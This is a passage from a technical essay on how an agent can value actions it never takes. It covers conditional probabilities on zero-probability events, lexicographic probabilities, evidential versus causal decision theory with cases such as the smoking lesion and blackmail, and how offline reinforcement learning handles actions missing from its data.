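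The axioms don't determine what that probability should be. If C covers every possibility, the last rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, this gives the usual ratio. When P(B) is zero, it becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). In the example with the slip and the corrupted judgement, the axioms allow any two probabilities for the causes given a that add up to 1, and the split between them is k again.

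The axioms make an exception to the addition rule that lets an agent assign 1 to everything given a particular condition. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen note that the ordinary ratio formula satisfies the axioms if every conditional probability is set to 1 whenever the condition has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this convention for logical inductors, so an agent can obey the axioms and still have useless values for the actions it doesn't take.

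Symmetry gives one answer to the question about the equator, but other questions about the globe have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose we know the point lies on the line from pole to pole through Greenwich, and we want the chance that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. If we narrow a wedge between two meridians down to that line, the answer is 1/2, because the wedge is wider near the equator. If we narrow a strip of even width instead, the answer is 60/180 = 1/3. Both shrink to the same line, so the line alone does not determine the probability.

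### Probabilities in layers

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) ranks unlikely events instead of giving them all probability zero. Its decision maker has a list of probability distributions. She judges her options by the first and uses the second only to break ties, the third only to break ties that remain, and so on.

Their example is a die that could land on a face, an edge or a corner. Each of the 6 faces has probability 1/6 in the first layer, each of the 12 edges has probability 1/12 in the second, and each of the 8 corners has probability 1/8 in the third. Landing on an edge is possible but infinitely less likely than landing on a face. Suppose one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. A decision-maker prefers the first bet if v is more than 1 and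 the second if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie in the first layer, and she prefers the second because it also pays if the die lands on an edge.

To condition on an event, she uses the first layer that gives it a positive probability. Given that the die does not land on a face, each edge has probability 1/12. For an agent that always takes the ten, the first layer contains only the case in which it takes the ten and gets 10. The second layer can contain the case in which it takes the five and gets 5. Taking the five then has a value of 5, even though it has probability zero in the first layer. Blume and colleagues prove that if every possibility has a positive probability in some layer, the decision maker has usable conditional probabilities for every event. In ordinary expected utility theory, by contrast, all options are equally good given an event of probability zero.

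Layers and trembles contain the same information when the possibilities are finite. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, combine three layers p₁, p₂ and p₃ into one ordinary distribution:

(1 − r₁)·p₁ + r₁·[(1 − r₂)·p₂ + r₂·p₃]

As r₁ and r₂ shrink to zero, this becomes a sequence of trembles. They also prove the reverse, that any sequence of distributions contains a subsequence that can be written in this form. Lee (2012) notes in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* that non-overlapping layers can also be read as Rényi's conditional probabilities. So an agent that switches from trembles to layers still has to choose k, which determines the probabilities of slips, 1/(1+k), and corrupted judgement, k/(1+k), in the second layer.

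One principle for filling the layers comes from proper equilibrium, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. It requires mistakes that hurt a player more to be infinitely less likely than mistakes that hurt her less. In a game from Blume and colleagues, two players each choose low, middle or high. Both get 2 if they both choose middle, and 3 if they both choose high. A player who expects the other to choose middle gets 2 from either middle or high, so the other player's possible mistakes break the tie. If the other player chooses low, middle gives her 1 and high gives her 0. If the other player chooses high, middle gives her 2 and high gives her 3. She should therefore choose middle if she thinks a slip to low is more likely than a slip to high, and high if she thinks the reverse.

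Trembling-hand perfection allows both players to choose middle, but proper equilibrium rules this out because it requires worse mistakes to be less likely. A player who expects middle loses 1 by slipping to low and nothing by slipping to high, so the slip to high must be more likely, and both players end up choosing high. This principle does not determine k in the earlier example, because it compares mistakes that lead to different actions, whereas a slip and corrupted judgement lead to the same action.

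### Should an agent predict its own choice?

Spohn and Levi deny that an agent should have probabilities for the options it is deliberating about, a view Levi summed up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." They would therefore reject the question that leads to 0/0.

Their best-known argument concerns betting. If someone thinks an event is 30% likely, she should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it happens. But suppose she is choosing between the five and the ten, and someone offers her a bet that pays a dollar if she takes the ten. She should buy it at any price below a dollar, because she can make sure she wins. If the bet instead pays $6 for taking the five and costs 50 cents, she should buy it and take the five, which leaves her with $10.50. What she would pay depends on the size of the prize and the value of the options, so it doesn't measure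 how likely she thinks each option is. Spohn and Levi also considered such probabilities useless for choosing, since an agent chooses an option for what it offers, not for how likely the agent is to choose it.

Another of Levi's arguments resembles the five-and-ten problem. An option is open to an agent only if, as far as the agent knows, it might take that option. Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose rationally and works out that the ten is better. It is then certain that it won't take the five, so the five is no longer an option and the agent has nothing left to choose between. Levi concluded that an agent should not assume its own rationality while it is deliberating.

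James Joyce, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), replied that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. He argued that beliefs about one's own decisions seem paradoxical because they are self-fulfilling, and that they are part of how a decision produces an action, though they do not help to justify it. Włodek Rabinowicz examined both the betting argument and the charge that such beliefs are useless in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and concluded that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. Hájek defended the same conclusion in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

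The replies to the betting argument are convincing. Betting on one's own action changes the reasons for taking it, so the bet is a poor measure of how probable a person thinks the action is, but the person may still have a probability for it. People also seem to need such probabilities. If a mountain pass is the slower route, a driver who has no probability for taking it today may also have none for arriving late.

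Levi's other argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to certainty. An agent that is 99.9% sure of taking the ten can still regard the five as open. A deterministic program that knows its own code may be unable to do this, since it can become certain of its action. Its designer could stop it from using a prediction of its own action until it has compared its options, as Spohn and Levi would recommend.

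The program would still need values to compare. If it treated conditional probabilities as basic, it could assign a probability to each outcome given a without assigning one to a itself. It would have to restrict the Popper-Rényi axioms, because they assign a probability to every event, including the agent's own action. It would also have to decide what to assume about why it took a. An agent that regards itself as choosing freely would probably rule out corrupted judgement and value a at 10. Working out what a malfunction would imply about the rest of the world is a further problem, which causal models are meant to address.

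### The remaining cost

Even when the value is defined, it can be hard to compute. Rejection sampling takes longer as the tremble shrinks, and an agent that instead forces the mistake in every draw has to know how to weight the different causes. In the example with the slip and the corrupted judgement, the value is easy to compute only because the payoffs and k are given.

Taylor's oracle is imaginary, and one commenter on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* is generally sceptical of decision theories that depend on a black box. The proof shows that a reflective distribution exists but gives no efficient way to find one. A conditional oracle answers a yes-or-no question about every combination of four programs from its set, with repeats allowed. Even with three programs, there are 3⁴ = 81 questions and 2⁸¹ (about 2 × 10²⁴) possible oracles.

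Basic conditional probabilities also take up a lot of space if an agent stores them one by one. The die can land in 26 ways, which combine into about 67 million conditions. Three layers need only 78 numbers, but a realistic model has far too many possibilities to list even once. The agent would have to compute its conditional probabilities from a compact model such as a Bayesian network, where inference is NP-hard in general. An agent that refuses to predict its own choice avoids one estimate, but the driver would still have to estimate how likely the pass is to be icy.

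## Can a causal model replace the conditional expectation?

Even an exact conditional expected utility can mislead an agent, because a very unlikely action may mainly be evidence that something has gone wrong. In the earlier example, the agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged it, so conditioning on turning right meant assuming damage. An intervention, do(A=a), sets the action from outside and so leaves the probability of damage unchanged.

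### What an unlikely action reveals

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the Cosmic Ray Problem, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, it takes the $100 almost only when a ray has struck, so the conditional value of the $100 is 100 − 1,000 = −$900. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1. But an EDT agent that almost always takes the $100 values the $1 at −$999 and takes the $100. Both agents forecast correctly, and each one's forecast leads it to keep its habit.

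Slight doubt about its own habit can lead the first agent to take the $100. Suppose a ray strikes with probability 10⁻⁹, and the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻⁸ to choosing the $100 undisturbed. A ray then causes only about one in eleven of the cases in which the agent takes the $100, so the expected value of taking it is about $9 and the agent does so. If the probability of choosing it undisturbed is 10⁻⁹, a ray causes half the cases and the expected value is −$400. As with trembles, the value depends on which rare cause is more likely. Under an intervention, the probability of a ray stays at 10⁻⁹ and the expected value is almost exactly $100.

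An older example is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% risk. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The chance of cancer is then 79.4% given smoking and 20.6% given not smoking. The conditional value is $207,000 for smoking and $794,000 for refraining, so an EDT agent refrains. Under an intervention, the risk is 50% either way. Smoking is then worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, so a CDT agent smokes.

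Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The agent must therefore live among people who decide differently, without knowing that they do, and must also be unsure of its own desires. Ellery Eells used this last point to defend EDT, in an argument now known as the tickle defence. If the lesion works by causing a craving, an agent that notices its craving already has evidence that it has the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence.

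### When conditioning and intervening agree

Although Christiano defends EDT, he calls its need to condition on the impossible an important argument for CDT in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018). In 2022 he argued that an EDT agent can use a causal model as a shortcut. His argument extends the tickle defence from cravings to everything that goes into a decision.

Suppose the driver hears a forecast each morning before choosing between the pass and the main road. A causal diagram of her situation has arrows from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to her choice, and from both the weather and her choice to her utility. The forecast warns of ice on half of all mornings. The pass is icy on 70% of mornings with a warning and 10% of mornings without one. As before, the pass is worth 12 if it is dry and −8 if it is icy, and the main road is worth 5. The driver takes the pass on 90% of mornings without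 a warning and 0.1% of mornings with one.

| What the driver takes into account | Value of the pass by conditioning | Value of the pass by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forecast | 9.99 | 4 |
| No warning | 10 | 10 |
| A warning | −2 | −2 |

The two methods disagree if she ignores the forecast, because taking the pass is evidence that there was no warning, but they agree once she takes the forecast into account. After a warning, the probability that she takes the pass and finds it icy is 0.001 × 0.7, and the probability that she takes it is 0.001. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 0.001, which reflects her habit of avoiding the pass, and leaves 0.7, the same chance of ice as before she considered her choice.

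The same cancellation works in general. Let z be the values of all the inputs to the decision, w any other facts that the action does not affect, and u the outcome. Then

P(u | a, z) = Σ P(w | z)·P(a | z)·P(u | a, w, z) / P(a | z)

where the sum runs over w. The factor P(a | z) appears above and below the line, so it drops out. What remains is the distribution of outcomes under do(A=a) for an agent that knows z.

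Christiano's argument then goes as follows:

1. An EDT agent should condition on its action together with every input to its decision.
2. A diagram that includes the agent's whole decision process is far too large for the agent to reason about.
3. Once the agent knows the inputs, its action gives no further evidence about anything upstream. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome runs through the action's effects.
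4. Conditioning on the action therefore gives the same answer as intervening on it.
5. The agent can update on its inputs and then drop everything upstream of the choice, including its own reasoning.

Replacing the conditional expectation with a causal model would remove much of the difficulty of computing an untaken action's expected utility. To evaluate taking the pass after a warning, the driver needs the chance of ice and the payoffs, but not a model of why she might take it.

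The argument holds only if the agent's beliefs have all the independencies the diagram implies and the agent conditions on every relevant input. Christiano considers causality a concept people developed for making decisions, rather than something fundamental that a decision theory must start from.

### Inputs the agent cannot see

An agent can know that a variable influences its decision without knowing the variable's value. For example, a person may suspect that her mood affects her choices but not know what mood she is in. She then can't condition on her mood, so her action may still be evidence about it. Traders in a market that forecasts the results of a policy have a similar problem if they don't know why a government would adopt it.

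If the driver had to choose without hearing the forecast, the intervention would give her the better estimate. If she always took the pass, she would get 4 on average, less than the 5 she would get from the main road. The conditional value of 9.99 applies only to mornings when a driver who hears the forecast takes the pass.

In Demski's version of the smoking lesion, the missing input is the agent's own preferences. Half of a batch of robots like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the others lose 1 if they smoke. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys them whether or not they smoke, so each of them loses 100. The robots choose according to their preferences, but the part of their program that holds their beliefs has no access to those preferences.

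Suppose the robots that dislike smoking smoke 1% of the time, as exploration. If the robots that like smoking always smoked, a robot that smoked would be 99% sure that it was on the list. The conditional value of smoking would then be about −89, so none of them would choose to smoke. If they also smoked only 1% of the time, smoking would give no evidence about the list, and they would gain 10 by smoking. EDT robots that like smoking therefore end up smoking about 1.5% of the time. CDT robots that like smoking always smoke, because smoking does not affect the list. Demski admits that this is a bad design for a robot, but finds it a plausible extrapolation from existing AI systems.

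### Actions that the inputs rule out

The factor P(a | z) cancels only if it is positive. If the driver never takes the pass after a warning, the conditional expectation for taking it is 0/0, while the intervention still gives −2. A commenter on Christiano's argument objects that the two rules agree only on actions with positive probability given the inputs.

The objection is serious because conditioning on more inputs makes the problem worse. A deterministic agent that knows every input to its decision, including its own program, assigns probability zero to every action it doesn't take. Intervening is equivalent to conditioning when the agent knows all these inputs, but then the conditional expected utility of every untaken action is undefined.

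Another commenter proposes adding a little noise to the action and shrinking the noise to zero. This is a tremble, so the limit again depends on what causes the rare action. The intervention in effect assumes that whatever makes the driver take the pass is unrelated to the ice.

Demski raises the same difficulty in *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*. He grants that EDT could imitate CDT by adding artificial uncertainty about the action, but asks what would determine the kind of uncertainty to add. The intervention provides a value where the conditional expectation is undefined, but the justification for that value has to come from the causal model, since there is no conditional expectation for it to equal.

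### Where the causal model comes from

An agent's observations may not determine which way the arrows in a causal model point. If rain causes puddles and puddles cause wet shoes, rain and wet shoes are independent once we know whether there are puddles. A chain from wet shoes to puddles to rain implies the same independence. Both models fit the same frequencies, but only the second predicts that pouring water on the street causes rain.

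Christiano replies that the agent's own decision belongs in the diagram. An agent that sometimes pours water on the street will find that this gets its shoes wet but doesn't make rain more likely, which rules out the reversed chain. But the agent has no such evidence about an action it never takes, so it has to rely on similar actions, other people's experience, or general knowledge of how the world works.

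It can also be unclear what counts as the action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT treats the action as a single node, although a machine's action arises from many transistors. If some actions take more computation than others and might make the machine overheat, a model that leaves out the transistors could miss this risk. The agent should ignore the link between its action and a fault in the cosmic-ray case, but here it should account for that link. Soares and Fallenstein think a causal model could probably represent such a case, but they don't consider it obvious how.

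### Copies and predictors

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6,288 + 1,048. Someone who sees one of them display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other displays it too, although neither affects the other. If she can't do the sum herself, she might still treat one display as evidence about the other even after reading a complete description of both machines. In a physical causal model, the displays are independent given that description, so her beliefs don't fit the model and Christiano's argument doesn't apply.

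A program that plays against an identical copy of itself is in a similar situation. In a prisoner's dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Copies make the same choice, so the conditional value is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. An intervention changes one player's action without changing the other's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent and its copy both defect and get $1,000 each.

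The copy does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Suppose that the programmers match the choice they predict, and that the payoffs are again 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The conditional value of cooperating is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while that of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An intervention again makes defecting look better by 1.

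Predictors can also make the value of an intervention depend on what the agent expects itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt an old story in which Death has predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the city he predicted. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. If the traveller expects to stay, intervening to flee looks better, because Death is probably in Damascus, but if she expects to flee, staying looks better. The two options are equal only when she gives a probability of 50.05% to staying. CDT never divides by the probability of staying, but its causal model still has to include her own reasoning, because Death's prediction depends on it.

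To handle the calculators, Christiano adds a node for the correct answer, with arrows to both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares base their functional decision theory on a similar idea. The agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that its program computes, so every copy of the agent and every accurate prediction changes along with its action, while lesions and cosmic rays stay the same. They say that EDT keeps too many correlations when evaluating a hypothetical action, and that CDT keeps too few.

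Their agent cooperates with its copy, stays in Damascus and takes the $100. But to evaluate an action it doesn't take, it has to suppose that a function has an output it does not have, which is mathematically impossible for a deterministic program. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of such suppositions.

### Deterministic laws

In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature determine what an agent will do. To model an intervention, we have to imagine that the agent does something else while the past stays the same, which would require a small violation of those laws.

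Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet that exploits this, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, made it inevitable that the agent would keep its arm down. If so, the agent gets $10 for raising its arm and $1 for keeping it down. If not, it loses $1 for raising its arm and $10 for keeping it down.

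Let p be the probability that the past made the agent keep its arm down. The agent can't change the past, so intervening on its action leaves p unchanged. The expected payoff in dollars is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 for raising the arm and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 for keeping it down. CDT therefore recommends raising the arm, whatever p is. But an agent that is certain of determinism knows that it will lose $1 if it raises its arm and win $1 if it doesn't.

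Kment concludes that an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its action, and CDT on the assumption that they do not. The overall value of an action is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks each assumption is. This gives the right answer about the bet. But an agent that is certain of determinism has to use the EDT value alone, and if it is also certain of its own choice, the value of the other action is again 0/0.

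Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* explains Adam Elga's proof that this conflict is not limited to interventions. Elga's agent is confident that a deterministic theory is true, and it can raise its hand or keep it down. In the bet on the theory, the agent wins by raising its hand if the theory is true and by keeping it down if the theory is false, so raising it seems right. In the bet on the past, the agent gets a large prize if the past was of a kind that, according to the theory, leads to a raised hand. It also gets a small prize for keeping its hand down. CDT recommends keeping it down, because the past is fixed.

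Elga shows that no way of supposing an action can support both choices, if it never gives a positive probability to an impossible combination:

1. If the agent raises its hand, the theory can be true only if the past was of the kind that leads to this. So, supposing a raised hand, such a past is at least as likely as the theory.
2. If the agent keeps its hand down, the past can have been of that kind only if the theory is false. So, supposing a lowered hand, such a past is at most as likely as the theory's being false.
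3. To raise its hand in the bet on the theory, the agent must think the theory more likely to be true, supposing a raised hand, than to be false, supposing a lowered one.
4. Such a past must therefore be more likely supposing a raised hand than supposing a lowered one. If the large prize is large enough, the agent should raise its hand in the bet on the past too.

Fusco defends CDT by denying that the agent has the same probabilities in both bets. Seeing the prizes changes the agent's probability that it will raise its hand, and therefore its beliefs about the past. If she is right, CDT can recommend both choices, but only to an agent that keeps track of its own likely behaviour.

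### When self-knowledge makes the rules agree

Demski's post gives conditions under which EDT and CDT lead to the same choices even if the agent can't observe everything upstream of its action. The agent has a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Both rules use the same Bayesian network, in which one node represents the mixed strategy and has an arrow to the action. Demski assumes that:

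- every action has at least some small probability ε;
- the agent knows its mixed strategy, and knowing it gives the agent no reason to change it;
- nothing except the mixed strategy directly influences the action.

If the agent knows that it will take the five with probability 0.01, then by taking the five it learns only how a random draw came out. The action gives no further evidence about the agent's program or anything else upstream of the action, so conditioning and intervening give the same values. This requires the agent to know its strategy but not how it arrived at it, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing every input. Demski also gives a version in which the agent knows its strategy only approximately and the rule for choosing a strategy varies continuously with its beliefs.

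Only EDT needs the minimum probability ε. The last condition excludes the Cosmic Ray Problem, because a ray influences the action directly. A drawback of the agreement is that both rules favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the random draw, as with Garrabrant's exploring agent. Demski accepts this and suggests handling such problems in other ways, such as choosing a policy in advance.

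A case of blackmail later made him much less optimistic. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that explains the whole setup. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and the agent would pay, or if there are termites and the agent would refuse.

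Given the letter, paying has a conditional value of −$1,000 because it implies that there are no termites, while refusing has a conditional value of −$1,000,000 because it implies that there are. An EDT agent therefore pays, even if it knows itself perfectly, although paying does nothing about termites. If the rumour has a 1% chance of being true, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one that would refuse loses $10,000. A CDT agent refuses because intervening on its action doesn't change the probability of termites.

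Demski's conditions don't cover this case. He had expected to say that if an EDT agent can't learn about causation by experimenting, there is no good account of it. But it seems clear that paying does not prevent termites, and he doesn't know where that causal knowledge comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would refuse to pay only if its probability of paying were zero, because it then couldn't evaluate paying at all.

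### Using the conditional value as a check

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for agents that use logical inductors. An ADT agent has several models of how its choices affect its payoff. It discards the models that predict badly and acts on the remaining one that predicts the highest payoff. It evaluates an action by substituting it into the model, which is similar to a causal intervention. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes a game in which the value this gives differs from the true conditional value.

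Suppose the agent plays chicken against an identical copy of itself. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. One of the agent's models correctly assumes that the copy does whatever the agent does. The other model wrongly treats the copy's behaviour as independent of the agent's choice. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight and crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 10 and the other gets 3.

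The correct model recommends swerving, for a payoff of 6. If the agent and its copy usually follow this model, the wrong model predicts that the copy will probably swerve, and so assigns a value of nearly 10 to going straight. The agent and its copy then switch to the wrong model. As they use it more often, its value for going straight falls, reaching 6 when they use the model 40% of the time. The agent therefore crashes into its copy in 40% of rounds and averages 3.6, although it could get 6 by always swerving. The conditional value of going straight is 0, because the copy goes straight whenever the agent does.

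*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* rejects the obvious remedy of using the conditional value instead of the substituted one, because the conditional value may be nonsense for a choice the agent almost never makes. A rich trader could keep the conditional value low forever, as in Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem.

The post instead uses the conditional value as a check. For each model, the agent multiplies the difference between the two values by the probability that it will use that model, and rejects the model if the product is clearly above zero. In the example, the product is 0.4 × (6 − 0) = 2.4, so the agent rejects the wrong model. If the agent allowed products up to 0.01, it could use the wrong model only about once in a thousand rounds. For a model that the agent almost never uses, the product is close to zero even if the two values are far apart, so the agent relies on the substituted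 value.

The post proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with this check eventually does almost as well on average as one that knows the true model. One condition is that the true model passes the agent's tests, which seems to be the hard part, according to the post.

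## What do learning systems use instead?

A program can do without a causal model if it has a record of how actions turned out in similar situations. Many reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards, use such a record to estimate the action-value function Q(s,a). This is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

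This function takes the action as an input, so the program never divides by its own probability of taking that action. A driver who takes the pass once in a million trips can still use that trip to estimate Q(dry morning, pass).

A common method is Q-learning. Each time the program takes action a in state s, gets a reward r and ends up in a new state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards the target

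y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the new state, including those the program has never tried there.

Learning systems can still make mistakes when their data omits information that influenced the recorded choices. Suppose a program learns from the log of the driver who listened to the forecast, but the log leaves the forecast out. The program then values the pass at 9.99 instead of 4 and always takes it. It can avoid this mistake only if the state includes the forecast.

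### Guessing beyond the record

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record and can't try any actions until it has finished learning. Researchers use this method where trials are expensive or dangerous, so the record often lacks many of the available actions.

If the program keeps its estimates in a table, an action missing from the data keeps whatever value the table started with. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove that Q-learning then learns the same values as if the missing action ended the episode with that starting value as the reward. The starting value is a convention and carries no information about the action, like the score of 1 that logical inductors give to ruled-out actions.

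Most programs use a neural network to estimate an action's value from similar actions. Suppose the record contains trips at 40, 50 and 60 km/h, with utilities of 3, 4 and 5 because faster trips save time. A straight line through these points gives 120 km/h a value of 11, but at that speed the car would leave the road at the first bend, for a utility of −100. The line fits the record perfectly, and the program has no data to correct it. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error.

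Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even if the guesses are right on average. Suppose the main road is worth 5 and the program's estimate of it is correct. Ten other roads are missing from the record. Each is worth 4, but the program's guess for each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one guess is 7 is 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%. The program then takes a road it values at 7 but which is worth only 4, less than the main road.

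The target spreads the error to earlier states. If the program would reach these roads one step later and γ is 0.9, it estimates the value of reaching them as 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, when the correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it would give up a certain reward of 6 to get there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which taking the maximum selects an overestimate and later updates carry it back to earlier states.

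An agent that can act would soon correct these overestimates by trying the roads, but an offline program can't do so while it learns. It may correct them once someone uses it, but the first trip at 120 km/h could end in a fatal crash.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two programs used the same learning method and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another, a program learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task.

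### Staying within the support

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed staying close to the support of the record, which is the set of actions with positive probability in a given state. One network learns to propose actions like those in the record, a second adjusts them slightly, and the program picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. In the speed example, it would choose about 60 km/h. Reweighting the data, as in importance sampling, would not be enough, because the record has no trips at 120 km/h to reweight.

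In a finite environment without chance, a simple version of the method provably does at least as well as whoever produced the data, starting from any state in the data. But the method can't find a much better action that nobody took, such as driving at 80 km/h if that were safe and worth 7.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the program consider every action but lower its estimates for unfamiliar ones. Their method, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the record. For a single decision and a table of values, the result is

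learned value = average in the record − α × (μ/β − 1)

Here μ is the probability the new policy assigns to the action, β is the action's share of the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the pass averages 10 and makes up 1% of the record, while the main road averages 5 and makes up the rest. If the new policy would choose each half the time and α is 0.1, the penalty for the pass is 0.1 × (0.5/0.01 − 1) = 4.9, so its learned value is 5.1. The main road's learned value rises to 5.05, so the pass still looks slightly better. If the pass made up only 0.1% of the record, its penalty would be 49.9 and its learned value −39.9.

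The probability of the action is again in the denominator, this time as the action's share of the record. Rare actions now get low values by design, rather than unreliable ones as before. If the action never occurs in the record, β is zero and the formula has no finite value. With values stored in a table, the estimate for that action would keep falling forever.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if every action occurs in the record and α is large enough, the estimated value of the new policy is very probably no higher than its true value. In the first example, the estimate is about 5.1 and the true value is 7.5. Such a bound makes disappointment less likely, but it can be far too low. Kumar and colleagues reported that their method often achieved two to five times the final reward of earlier methods.

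Later work tries to refine the penalty. *RankQ* (2026) argues that the pessimism has no limit, so long training can push the values of unfamiliar actions too low. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate beneficial unfamiliar actions from harmful ones and penalise only the harmful ones. In one check on 10,000 states, the actions it classed as beneficial had higher estimated values than the others. This is weak evidence that they are better, because the estimates come from the same kind of learned function whose accuracy is in doubt.

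### When pessimism costs more than it saves

According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods still keep the policy near the data, keep unfamiliar actions out of the targets, or lower those actions' values. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such caution is always necessary.

Their simplest test has two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the record contains only plays of that machine. They trained a collection of models on the record, and the models disagreed about ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. A program with a large enough penalty for disagreement always plays the first machine, even if the second always pays out. Their own program instead maximises its average reward over all the models. It first tries the second machine briefly, because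 it loses only a little if that machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better, and then settles on the better one.

For harder tasks, their program, NEUBAY, learns from imagined episodes in 100 models of the world. It ends an episode when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. These episodes often last hundreds of steps, which reduces overestimation because the program relies more on the imagined rewards and less on its estimate of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 13% after 200. When Ni and colleagues made the program end episodes much earlier, its average score on 12 simulated walking and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

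They also added penalties of different strengths to their own program:

| Strength of penalty | Average score, 12 walking and hopping datasets | Average score, 9 similar datasets with narrower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the program's other settings to suit it. The averages also hide large differences, such as on one hopping dataset, where a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

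NEUBAY was not the best method overall. The strongest cautious rival averaged 83.6 on the first group of datasets and 73.3 on the second. On six maze datasets, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best rival that also used a world model. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY set a new best average on seven, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but fairly broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Caution therefore seems to help most when the recorded behaviour is decent but covers few alternatives, and to do the most harm when the best actions are rare or missing.

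Published scores probably overstate how well all these methods perform. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and chose some settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for testing extensively in this way, often without documenting it. Someone who uses offline learning because trials are dangerous can't choose settings this way.

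### Asking for a high return

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions without estimating their values. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes it as taking in a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go and predicting the next action. The return-to-go is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. During training, the network learns which actions preceded which returns. The user then asks for a high return, and the network produces the action that usually went with one in training.

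This reverses the conditional expectation. Instead of the average return R given an action, the network estimates the probability of an action given a return:

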